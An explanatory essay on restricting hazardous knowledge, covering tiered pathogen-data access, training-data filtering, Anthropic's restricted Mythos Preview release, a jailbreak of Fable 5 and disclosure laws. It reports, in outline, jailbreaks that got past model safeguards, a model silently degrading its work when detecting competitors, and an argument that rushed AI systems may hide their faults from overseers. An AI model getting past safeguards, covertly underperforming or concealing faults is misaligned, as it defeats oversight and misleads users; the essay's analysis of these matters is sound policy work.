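| BDL-4 | What makes some variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than the known forms | Users who have passed screening in advance |

The vast majority of biological data would be BDL-0 and stay open. The names are modeled on laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales are unrelated, so BDL-3 data need not come from a level 3 laboratory.

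Each level keeps the controls of the levels below it and adds more. At BDL-1, the provider records who uses the data and limits how much each person can download at a time. BDL-2 adds physical security keys and hidden watermarks, which could show where a leaked copy came from. At BDL-3, the provider can also plant decoys, such as a protein that could not fold, and investigate anyone who uses one. Some of these tools are immature. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that watermarks may not survive editing, and that honest researchers might use a badly designed decoy by mistake.

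### Bringing the code to the data

A provider that sends someone a copy of a dataset cannot reliably get it back. At the top two levels, researchers would instead use a trusted research environment, a secure computer system that holds the data and lets approved users send programs to it. The programs run without an incoming internet connection, and reviewers check the results before releasing them.

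OpenSAFELY in England and the National COVID Cohort Collaborative in the United States already let health researchers study medical records without taking the records away. These systems check results mainly to protect patients' privacy. A system for pathogen data would also have to stop dangerous sequences or instructions from leaving.

Training an AI model makes the last check much harder. A reviewer can see whether a table of averages identifies a patient, but can't learn everything a trained model can do by reading its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that make it up. Bloomfield and colleagues would therefore forbid users to take away the raw weights of a model trained on the most hazardous data. Training also needs far more computing power than most medical statistics. The health systems' success is good evidence that researchers can work without holding the data, but weaker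 evidence that they could train large models this way.

### The Pathogen Data Board

Under the proposal, scientists would classify their data before collecting them, ideally with a simple tool. A committee at their institution or in their region would review the classification. Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules and review the most worrying experiments itself, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics.

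Bloomfield and colleagues want the board to be separate from NIH because they doubt that an agency can be objective about research it pays for. They also want the rules to cover private companies that take no federal money. If Congress were slow to act, NIH could start with rules for the scientists it funds, though this would bring back both problems.

Under the proposal, scientists would have a guaranteed deadline for decisions and a right of appeal to an independent body. These protections are a response to NIH's record with human genetic data. Its committees can take months to answer a request for access, some researchers consider their decisions arbitrary, and appealing is difficult or impossible. The proposal does not specify the length of the deadline or what would happen if a committee missed it. Without an automatic consequence, such as provisional access to the lower levels, the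 guarantee might not help much. The right of appeal is probably more useful, since officials who withhold too much seldom have to justify it.

The definitions of the levels still need work. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise earlier American rules for asking scientists what they "reasonably anticipated" from an experiment, but their own definitions use the same phrase. They expect the board to replace it with lists of virus families, types of data and quantities. Such lists would be easier to apply consistently, but they would also be an attention hazard, meaning they could draw people to the most dangerous data.

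### What happens when a model lacks the data

The scheme depends on withheld data making a model less capable. The developers of ESM3, a model that designs proteins, left viral proteins out of its training data. Bloomfield and colleagues report that this noticeably lowered its scores on tests involving viruses. Those scores measure general skill with viral proteins, so they don't show how much harder the model became to misuse.

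Evo 2 gives stronger evidence. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues trained it without the genomes of any viruses that infect organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including humans (*Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*). They then compared its predictions of how mutations affect proteins with laboratory measurements. For bacterial and human proteins, the predictions matched the measurements about as well as those of the best comparable models, but for proteins from human viruses there was no correlation. When testers tried to make Evo 2 produce such proteins, its output was effectively random.

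Brixi and colleagues did not train a second Evo 2 with the missing viruses included, so they could not measure exactly how much of the failure came from leaving them out. Viral proteins evolve quickly and might have been difficult for the model anyway. But the model does well elsewhere, so the complete lack of correlation here suggests that the missing data mattered a great deal.

The best-controlled experiment used ordinary text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, with and without documents related to biological threats. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and learned from 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, which was 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main stage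 of training. Many of these must have been harmless. A gentler version used a second AI model to keep some harmless documents in the final stage. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with multiple-choice questions on biology related to biological threats but harmless in itself. They had to clean up the test first, because anyone who always picked the longest of the four answers would have scored 46 per cent. On a harder version, in which the model rated each answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

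The effect of filtering was also fairly durable. It withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times as much as safeguards added only after training. But *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found that later training can still restore some of the ability that filtering removes, which is one reason to control the data as well as leave them out of particular models.

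A filtered model could still answer a question if the user supplied a passage containing the answer. This is less of a concern with someone acting alone, since a person who can find the passage can also read it. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a company that keeps its model on its own computers could even make use of this ability by connecting the model to a database of sensitive biology only for trusted users.

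*Deep Ignorance* shows that developers can keep a particular subject out of a small language model with little extra computation and without obvious damage to its other abilities. The result may not hold for a much larger model, which might work out the missing facts by reasoning. The test also measured knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon.

### The screening study and its sensitive data

A dataset can also be dangerous because it records the weaknesses of a defence. DNA synthesis companies use software to compare orders with known dangerous sequences. In 2023, Microsoft researchers found that AI design tools could produce altered versions of dangerous proteins, such as the poison ricin, that this software did not reliably recognise.

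The researchers handled the problem like a software flaw. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, they worked confidentially with screening companies and other partners for ten months and published only after the companies had widely adopted improved software. The study appeared in *Science* on 2 October 2025. Its abstract, reproduced in *The Paraphrase Project*, reports that the changes greatly improved detection of the altered proteins most likely to work like the originals.

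The study was done entirely on computers, so it showed a gap in the screening but not that anyone could have made a working toxin. Laboratory tests with harmless proteins have since suggested that the design tools may not be good enough to disguise a protein and keep it working. In July 2026, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues found in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* that the improved software also held up in a harder test. They expect the software to become less effective as design tools improve, and want new software that can predict what a sequence does.

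Other scientists needed the data and code to check the *Science* study, but these could also have helped someone defeat the screening. Microsoft consulted government agencies and biosecurity organisations, which disagreed about how much to publish. It decided to release the material in tiers, with access managed by the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva. The lowest tier contains low-risk summaries, and higher tiers contain sensitive technical data and the most important software.

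Researchers who want access apply to IBBIS, giving their identity, their employer and what they intend to do. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether they are legitimate scientists doing relevant work. Approved researchers must sign an agreement that includes a promise not to disclose the material. IBBIS can declassify material when the risk subsides, and if it can no longer manage access, another trusted organisation is to take over. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for the arrangement permanently.

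American officials wanted something similar for the bird flu papers in 2011 but never managed it. Microsoft had an easier task because it is a private company outside the Freedom of Information Act, it could prepare before submitting its paper, and no country with an outbreak urgently needed the withheld details.

Wittmann and colleagues used the arrangement again for their 2026 study, depositing its sensitive data with IBBIS. Neither IBBIS nor Microsoft seems to have published how many people have applied, how many the committee refused or how long its decisions took. One of the scientists behind both studies works at IBBIS, which gives the organisation useful expertise but makes it less independent of the research whose data it holds.

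Keeping the data secret permanently is also difficult. Suppose 100 approved researchers hold the most sensitive tier for 20 years. The chance that one of them leaks it is 0.8 per cent at the lowest leak rate Grimes estimated, but 39 per cent at his rate for the FBI's forensic scandal. Declassification therefore matters as much as vetting. If companies replace the vulnerable software quickly enough, a later leak will do little harm.

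### Objections to the data levels

Much pathogen data is already public, and the proposal applies only to new data. Its defenders reply that the public data are not the most useful kind. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026) discusses a National Academies report which found that good datasets are scarce outside a few areas, such as protein sequences and structures. Measuring the effects of a virus's mutations is expensive and requires expertise. This is a good reason to control such measurements, which belong mostly to the upper levels, but a much weaker reason to restrict more ordinary viral sequences at BDL-1, since many similar ones are free to download.

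Models may also learn dangerous skills from permitted data. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that a model usually needs data closely related to a task, especially measurements of what viruses do. They acknowledge that some models already predict from sequences alone how well viruses will thrive, and that their levels would need revising if models turned out to generalise well. Evo 2 provides some evidence for their assumption, because it was trained on human DNA and viruses that infect bacteria but did not learn to make useful predictions about human viruses. A larger model, or one that combines biological data with the scientific literature, might learn to do so. NTI considers it an open question whether controls on human pathogens alone would be enough.

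Other developers don't have to follow one developer's precautions. While the developers of Evo 2 were leaving viruses out, another team built LucaVirus, a model specifically for studying them, described in *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses*. National rules have the same weakness, because a dataset published freely in one country is available everywhere. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that their system can work in the long run only if every country with significant biological research adopts similar rules.

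There is some reason to begin in the United States, because most of the data in the higher levels come from there, according to the programme notes for *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity*, a Lawfare podcast interview with two of the proposal's authors. American rules could therefore delay the spread of these data even if other countries did nothing. But if American officials decide who may study the data, other countries may stop sending virus samples, as Indonesia once did.

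Restrictions could lead to deaths if they slow the response to an epidemic, so the proposal lifts them for any pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. But it can be hard to tell when an outbreak has become significant. In the first weeks, scientists may have only a handful of cases, and the restricted data could help them judge how serious the outbreak is. Releasing the data automatically when a few agreed signs appear would be safer than waiting for a committee to meet. The exemption also carries a lasting risk, because nobody can withdraw the data when the outbreak ends, and the pathogen is known to spread.

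Small laboratories would find the rules hardest to follow. A trusted research environment with enough computing power for AI is too expensive for a university with a few virologists to build. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a shared one, with users' fees covering some of the running costs. Those fees could still exclude poorer laboratories, including many in the countries where new outbreaks are most likely, unless the operators charge them less.

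The data levels could also add to scientists' paperwork. American agencies already have their own incompatible agreements for using biological data. *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, 2026) proposes replacing them with a single tiered system. Some scientists might have fewer forms to fill in if the data levels replaced those agreements. If the levels were added to them instead, large companies with lawyers would cope, but some small laboratories would probably give up work on viruses that they could have helped to control.

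## How AI developers restrict research and models

Leaving dangerous data out of training limits what a model can learn. A developer that already has a capable model can still decide who may use it and how much to publish about it. OpenAI first drew public attention to this decision in 2019.

### GPT-2's staged release

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could continue a piece of writing for several paragraphs. The company published a paper and a much smaller version but held back the full model because it worried that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online and automate spam and abuse. OpenAI also called the decision an experiment, meant to give AI researchers practice before models became more dangerous.

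| Date in 2019 | Largest version published |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion |

In August, two recent master's graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own model, the same size as the full GPT-2. They trained it with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had announced a similar plan in June but dropped it after talking to OpenAI and others. OpenAI withheld its full model for less than nine months, and outsiders had a rough substitute after six months.

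OpenAI used the delay to study the risks with four outside research groups, and described the results in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). In a Cornell survey, readers gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, and text from the next largest version 6.72, so withholding the full model made little difference to how convincing the text was. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse by November.

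Critics had said the danger was exaggerated, and some suspected a publicity stunt. The lack of misuse supports them, though the smaller versions may not have been useful enough to attract criminals. The staged release was still sensible given the uncertainty, because each stage gave OpenAI evidence before it took another step it could not reverse.

### Structured access

OpenAI kept the weights private when it released GPT-3 in 2020. Customers sent text to OpenAI's computers and got the model's answer back. Toby Shevlane, who had studied the GPT-2 dispute with Allan Dafoe, called this kind of arrangement "structured access" in a 2022 paper. The developer lets people use an AI system under conditions without giving them the system itself.

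Someone who downloads open weights can run the model privately, retrain it to remove its safeguards and pass on copies, and nobody can take the weights back once they are published. With structured access, the developer can refuse some requests, watch for misuse, ban a customer and tighten the rules when a new danger appears. It can also start with strict limits and loosen them later.

The developer also gains a lot of power over everyone else. It can raise prices or cut off a critic, and scientists who can only send questions to a model cannot examine its inside. Structured access does not fully prevent copying, because competitors can train their own models on the answers, which is called distillation. It fails completely if someone steals the weights.

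### Claude Mythos Preview

A major test of restricted access began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. It was a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software and turning them into working attacks. Anthropic's reasons, quoted that day by the programmer Willison (2026), were that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that other developers would soon have similar models. Anthropic wanted to give the software industry time to prepare.

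According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the company gave access to the model to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use it for defence. Anthropic set the price at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, but offered up to $100 million in free use. It also gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software.

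By 22 May the partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, according to Anthropic's progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic had also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, where it flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of these. They found that 91 per cent were real and 62 per cent were as serious as the model had estimated.

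Fixing the flaws took much longer than finding them. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the volunteers and companies who maintain the open-source projects, and they had fixed 75, or 14 per cent. Many of the reports were recent, and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so the true figure was probably higher. But several maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. A head start protects people only if they use it to install fixes, so the shortage of maintainers limited what the restriction could achieve.

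Access was also narrow. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet security requirements, and for most of them Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect over 100 million people. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledges that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers will probably need such tools. Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks told Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) that a capability limited to 200 organisations "barely moves the needle for the industry". This underrates the programme, because a fix to Windows or Firefox protects everyone who installs it, but he is right about organisations that write their own software, which nobody else will fix. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber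 Landscape* adds that open-source developers, whose code many others depend on, may lack both money and access.

### Whether the model was so unusual

Some people thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model can exploit a known flaw. On this combined measure, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (plausible range three to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Part of the confusion arose because some tests used an early version of Mythos Preview that was not much better than GPT-5.5.

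The evidence that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws is weaker. Publicly recorded serious flaws at 21 large organisations rose to 262 per cent above their 2025 average in May, but the organisations were also spending far more on looking for them. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data whose maintainers had already used other AI tools, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Anthropic had good reason to worry about attacks, but defenders could have found many of the same flaws with models already on sale.

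Anthropic released a public version, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement. Fable 5 has separate AI systems, called classifiers, that look for dangerous requests and pass them to a weaker model. Anthropic set them to be overcautious, so they caught most questions about biology and chemistry, but they interrupted fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past the safeguards on a wide range of dangerous tasks, without finding one, but AISI made progress towards one in a short test. Project Glasswing's partners got Mythos 5, the same model without the cybersecurity safeguards.

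The public thus got most of the model's abilities after nine weeks, but not its full hacking ability. Epoch AI's October estimate of how far open-weight models lag in cybersecurity put the best of them at roughly the level of the best closed models of March or April. The estimate is too imprecise to show whether they had matched Mythos Preview. If they had, defenders got about six months before anyone could download a similar model without safeguards. That is close to the 24-week head start that Landolt and colleagues had calculated, and at the short end of the six to 12 months in which Anthropic expected many companies to catch up.

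### An export ban on a model

Three days after Fable 5 came out, the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and took effect immediately. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut off both new models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the order an escalation in the use of export controls. Earlier controls on encryption had stopped companies from selling a product abroad, but this order also covered foreigners using a service inside the United States.

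The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get past some of Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a model with hundreds of millions of users. Anthropic said that other models, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that even much weaker models could write the same code. If so, the ban did not keep this ability from foreigners, who could download Kimi K2.7.

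The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon researchers' method in over 99 per cent of attempts but also interrupted ordinary programming work more often. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to models and quick notice of serious jailbreaks. Anthropic and several partners began to draft a common scale for rating jailbreaks. It would measure how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Lewis and colleagues apply the first criterion to biological findings, and the Amazon jailbreak would score low on it.

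### Checking who is asking

A classifier assesses only the request, and a security engineer testing a company's network may ask the same question as a criminal, so developers have started to check the person too. OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026. Individuals can verify their identity and companies can apply for their staff, after which the models refuse fewer of their security questions. In 2025, OpenAI had already offered vetted life scientists a less restricted version of GPT-5 that would answer detailed dual-use questions but still refuse to help with weapons.

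Anthropic initially chose partners for Project Glasswing by the importance of their software, whereas OpenAI verifies users' identities. OpenAI's method reaches many more small defenders, but a verified identity does not prove good intentions. Verification mainly deters people who fear being traced. The two companies' approaches have since become more similar. Anthropic has its own verification programme for security professionals, and in August it announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* that customers could use Mythos 5 through its code-scanning product.

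*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposed turning such programmes into a general system. Developers would define categories of risky output, such as advanced virology, and publish the credentials each one requires. When a model began to write something in a restricted category, the system would check the user's credentials and stop the answer if they were missing. It would answer ordinary questions without a check and refuse clearly harmful requests from anyone. Wybitul suggested starting with one restricted tier, covering bioengineering, chemical synthesis and advanced cybersecurity, for people whose institutions confirm that they work in those fields.

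This would help against an attacker who splits a forbidden question into many innocent-looking ones, since all of them would fall into the same category. Wybitul also proposed building the classifier into the model. During training, a small section would learn the restricted subject, and a gate would open whenever the model needed that section. The system could then check whether the gate is open instead of relying on a separate, less capable monitor. Nobody has yet shown that this works in a large model.

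Checking credentials can confirm that someone is a virologist, but it can't rule out malicious intent. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an American army biodefence laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He would have passed such a check. Meanwhile, an honest researcher at a small university abroad might wait months for approval. Requiring credentials would still greatly reduce the number of possible attackers, and a developer could keep records of what verified users ask.

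### Secrecy inside research organisations

Developers can restrict a model and still publish the ideas they used to build it. Two AI safety organisations tried to keep such ideas secret because they feared that sharing them would speed up the development of AGI.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, announced in November 2018 that it would no longer publish most of its research unless someone explicitly decided to release it, usually because doing so would help safety. Its executive director, Nate Soares, argued that researchers would also think more freely if they did not have to consider whether each new idea was safe to share.

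Two years later, MIRI reported that its leaders considered most of the research it had begun in 2017 a failure. Most ambitious research fails, so secrecy may not have been the cause. But secrecy kept outsiders from learning from the failures or checking whether a rejected idea deserved another attempt, and donors had to judge the work largely on trust. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, wrote in 2021 that staff were told not to discuss research with one another because some of them had secret projects. MIRI therefore lost some of the criticism, even from its own staff, that Kantrowitz thought secret programmes most need.

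Conjecture, which Connor Leahy helped to found after giving up his GPT-2 plan, published a more detailed policy in 2022. It labels every project secret, private or public. Only named individuals may know about a secret project. Certain groups, such as the staff of another safety organisation, may know about a private one, and anyone may know about a public one. Staff may say that they work on secret projects but should not reveal how many there are or what they are about. Anyone who intentionally leaks information loses their job.

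Conjecture justified the labels with a calculation. If each of 30 employees has a 95 per cent chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all of them do is 0.95³⁰, or 21 per cent. Each person's 5 per cent chance of a leak is far above any of Grimes's estimates, even over ten years, but it is reasonable for careless talk. At the Manhattan Project's rate, each employee would have a 6 per cent chance of letting something slip in a decade. Conjecture's employees also mix with other AI researchers, who could use what they heard.

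The rules make secrecy much easier to impose than to lift. Anyone can ask to make a new project secret, and the coordinator needs a good reason to refuse. Publishing a private project requires the agreement of every member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders. This protects against the unilateralist's curse, but so many people can block publication that some harmless projects will stay hidden too.

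Conjecture also recognised that secrecy is hard on people. Many of its staff were young immigrants whose friends were mostly colleagues, and talking about work was a large part of their social life. The company considered making sure everyone had some work that wasn't secret, and letting a trusted friend know the outline of a secret project. It planned to review the policy every three months, but does not seem to have published any results.

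### Safety and commercial reasons

MIRI and Conjecture had little to sell, so their motives for secrecy were fairly clear, but large AI companies can profit from it. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it did not disclose the model's size, training data or methods, citing both competition and safety. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told *The Verge* that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition.

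What a company gives up by restricting a model can help separate its reasons. Anthropic gave up sales of its best model by withholding Mythos Preview, and several of the partners that got access, including Google and Microsoft, also compete with it in AI. This is evidence of a real concern about safety. The restriction also benefited Anthropic commercially, because it drew worldwide attention to the model while Anthropic and OpenAI were racing to go public. CNA's *Anthropic rolls out public version of Mythos without cybersecurity capability* put Anthropic's valuation at $965 billion that June and suggested that a wider release might extend the company's momentum.

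Restrictions also differ in whom they hinder. Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier hinders hackers. Its classifier against distillation hinders competitors, though Anthropic also argues that competitors might release a copy without safeguards. A third measure is harder to defend. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* reports that Fable 5 became less useful, without telling the user, when it detected someone trying to build a competing frontier model. Slowing such work might make the world safer, but it certainly protects Anthropic's business, and people can't challenge a restriction they don't know about.

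AI companies are least reliable on safety when it would cost them the most. Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* that these companies usually notice serious risks long before governments do, but have often stopped short of restricting valuable models. The paper calls for a permanent forum in which developers and outside security experts decide together which abilities to limit.

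### Training very capable AI in secret

A company can also hide that it has a model. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, argued against this in the project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He guessed that companies typically announced a new capability three to nine months after it first existed. He expected the first company with AGI to wait longer, because publicity could bring a public backlash, faster competitors or a government shutdown, and to use the AGI to build still better systems.

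Kokotajlo thinks this would be unsafe because only a few dozen people would be checking whether the AI was trustworthy, and a handful of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. Some faults in an AI system are easy to notice and fix, but others would lead the system to hide them. He expects hurried work to produce at least a few faults that the system hides, and one could be catastrophic if the AI is more capable than the people checking it.

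He thinks it would be unethical even if the AI worked perfectly. The few people in control could use the AI to take over the government, or do something less extreme to avoid answering for risks they had taken. Telling the president would not solve this, because a president who had agreed to the secrecy would probably treat a whistleblower as a traitor.

Kokotajlo used to believe that openness was dangerous because it would make competitors race harder. He changed his mind because he thinks they are already racing about as hard as they can, and that China's government would find out anyway. He points out that the Manhattan Project hid the bomb from Congress more successfully than from Stalin. He still wants model weights kept secret, but he wants companies to publish their best internal test scores and their reasons for thinking their systems are safe, and to let employees criticise those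 reasons in public. He also wants them to give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models that staff are using.

The main reply, from a commenter on *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, is that such openness would speed up other companies a great deal. It would show them which research directions worked, help them raise money and let them train on the model's answers. American companies probably do not spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project, so they would learn more from disclosure than Kokotajlo's comparison suggests. Another commenter answered that insiders and investors already mostly know what is going on, while everyone else can dismiss rumours as hype until a credible source confirms them.

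The reply is strongest against outside access and weakest against published scores. A test score shows that something is possible, which Wiener thought was halfway to finding it, but it does not explain the method. Under the formula for rediscovery, a leading company with an average lead of three months would see it fall to six weeks if disclosure doubled the speed of all its competitors. That would matter if the company planned to spend the other six weeks on safety. But so few people at the company would be checking the system that thousands of outside researchers would probably do more good in that time. Disclosure that speeds up the whole field also leaves everyone less time to prepare, however, and Kokotajlo's argument depends heavily on his guess that the field could hardly go faster.

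Another commenter doubted that openness would prevent a concentration of power, because nobody has a reliable way to combine everyone's wishes into instructions for an AI. This is a good reason not to expect too much from disclosure, but people who know about a plan can still object to it, even if they cannot agree on a better one.

### Redacted reports and selected reviewers

Companies can show sensitive evidence to a few outsiders and publish the rest. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, has reviewed the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on chemical and biological risks. The full text of such a report may describe exactly where a model helps a weapon-maker most, which would be both a data hazard and an attention hazard. A reviewer who has read it can judge whether the redacted parts support the company's conclusion, and whether the company removed them because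 they were dangerous or because they were embarrassing.

An outside reviewer is better than a claim of secrecy that nobody checks, like the Air Force's over its accident report. But the public still has to trust the reviewer, and the company usually chooses the reviewer, sets the deadline and can decline to invite a harsh critic again. A reviewer's willingness to disagree is therefore informative. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on whether its models might sabotage the company's work. METR agreed that the risk was very low but criticised some of the reasoning.

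### What the law requires

Such disclosures were voluntary until recently, but some are now required by law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's similar RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, with extra duties for developers of models that could cause large-scale harm.

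| Law | What large developers must disclose | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | How they manage catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model | The public |
| SB 53 | Serious safety incidents within 15 days, and regular summaries of the risks from models used internally | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| RAISE Act | How they manage catastrophic risks | The public |
| RAISE Act | Serious safety incidents within 72 hours | New York State |
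| EU AI Act | Technical documents, risk assessments and serious incidents | The EU's AI Office |
| EU AI Act | A summary of the training data | The public |

SB 53 lets developers redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law also protects certain employees who report dangers.

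The summaries about internal models partly address Kokotajlo's worry, because a company can no longer legally hide all the risks of an unreleased system from outsiders. But the summaries go to one state office, not to the public, and the office must rely on the company's own assessment. Its ability to recognize when a company has been complacent depends on its staff.

Congress has not passed a comparable federal law. The three main proposals of late 2026, which Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet*, would mostly have companies disclose more to the government. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let officials block dangerous ones. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced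 model. The SAFE AI Act, still a draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies. It comes closest to ending secret training, since the evaluators could see unannounced models. But it would also give more people the chance to leak or misuse what they saw, and it would do little to meet Kokotajlo's demand that the public should know too.

### Restricting AI research by treaty

Disclosure laws leave companies free to do the research. MIRI, which once kept its own ideas secret, now wants governments to restrict AI research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by MIRI researchers, proposes a treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor smaller ones. The treaty would also forbid research that makes advanced AI easier to build or helps people evade the limits.

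The ban on research follows from the limit on computing, because better methods let developers reach the same performance with less computing power. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the computing power a language model needs to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that now needs 100 times the permitted amount would fit under the limit in about four and a half years. A treaty that controlled only chips would therefore have to keep lowering the limit until it covered computers that many people own. Dath ilan combines slower computing with hidden research for the same reason.

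Research is much harder to inspect than a data centre, and the history of biological weapons is discouraging. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention that banned them, which had no system of inspections, then ran a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. An AI treaty could do better by counting chips and protecting whistleblowers, and large experiments would still need computing power that inspectors can find. But as AI does more of the research, a secret programme needs fewer people, which leaves fewer who might reveal it.

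The forbidden subjects would also be difficult to define. A method that makes training cheaper helps a hospital's model as much as a dangerous one, and a detailed list would draw attention to the methods it banned. In the United States, a ban on publishing such methods would face Bernstein's objection to the encryption rules, that source code is speech. Some AI safety research would probably become illegal too, because it often requires building and studying capable models. MIRI's researchers accept these losses because they think superintelligence would probably kill everyone. For someone who considers that unlikely, the treaty would give up a great deal of useful science and require intrusive inspections to prevent a danger that might never arrive.
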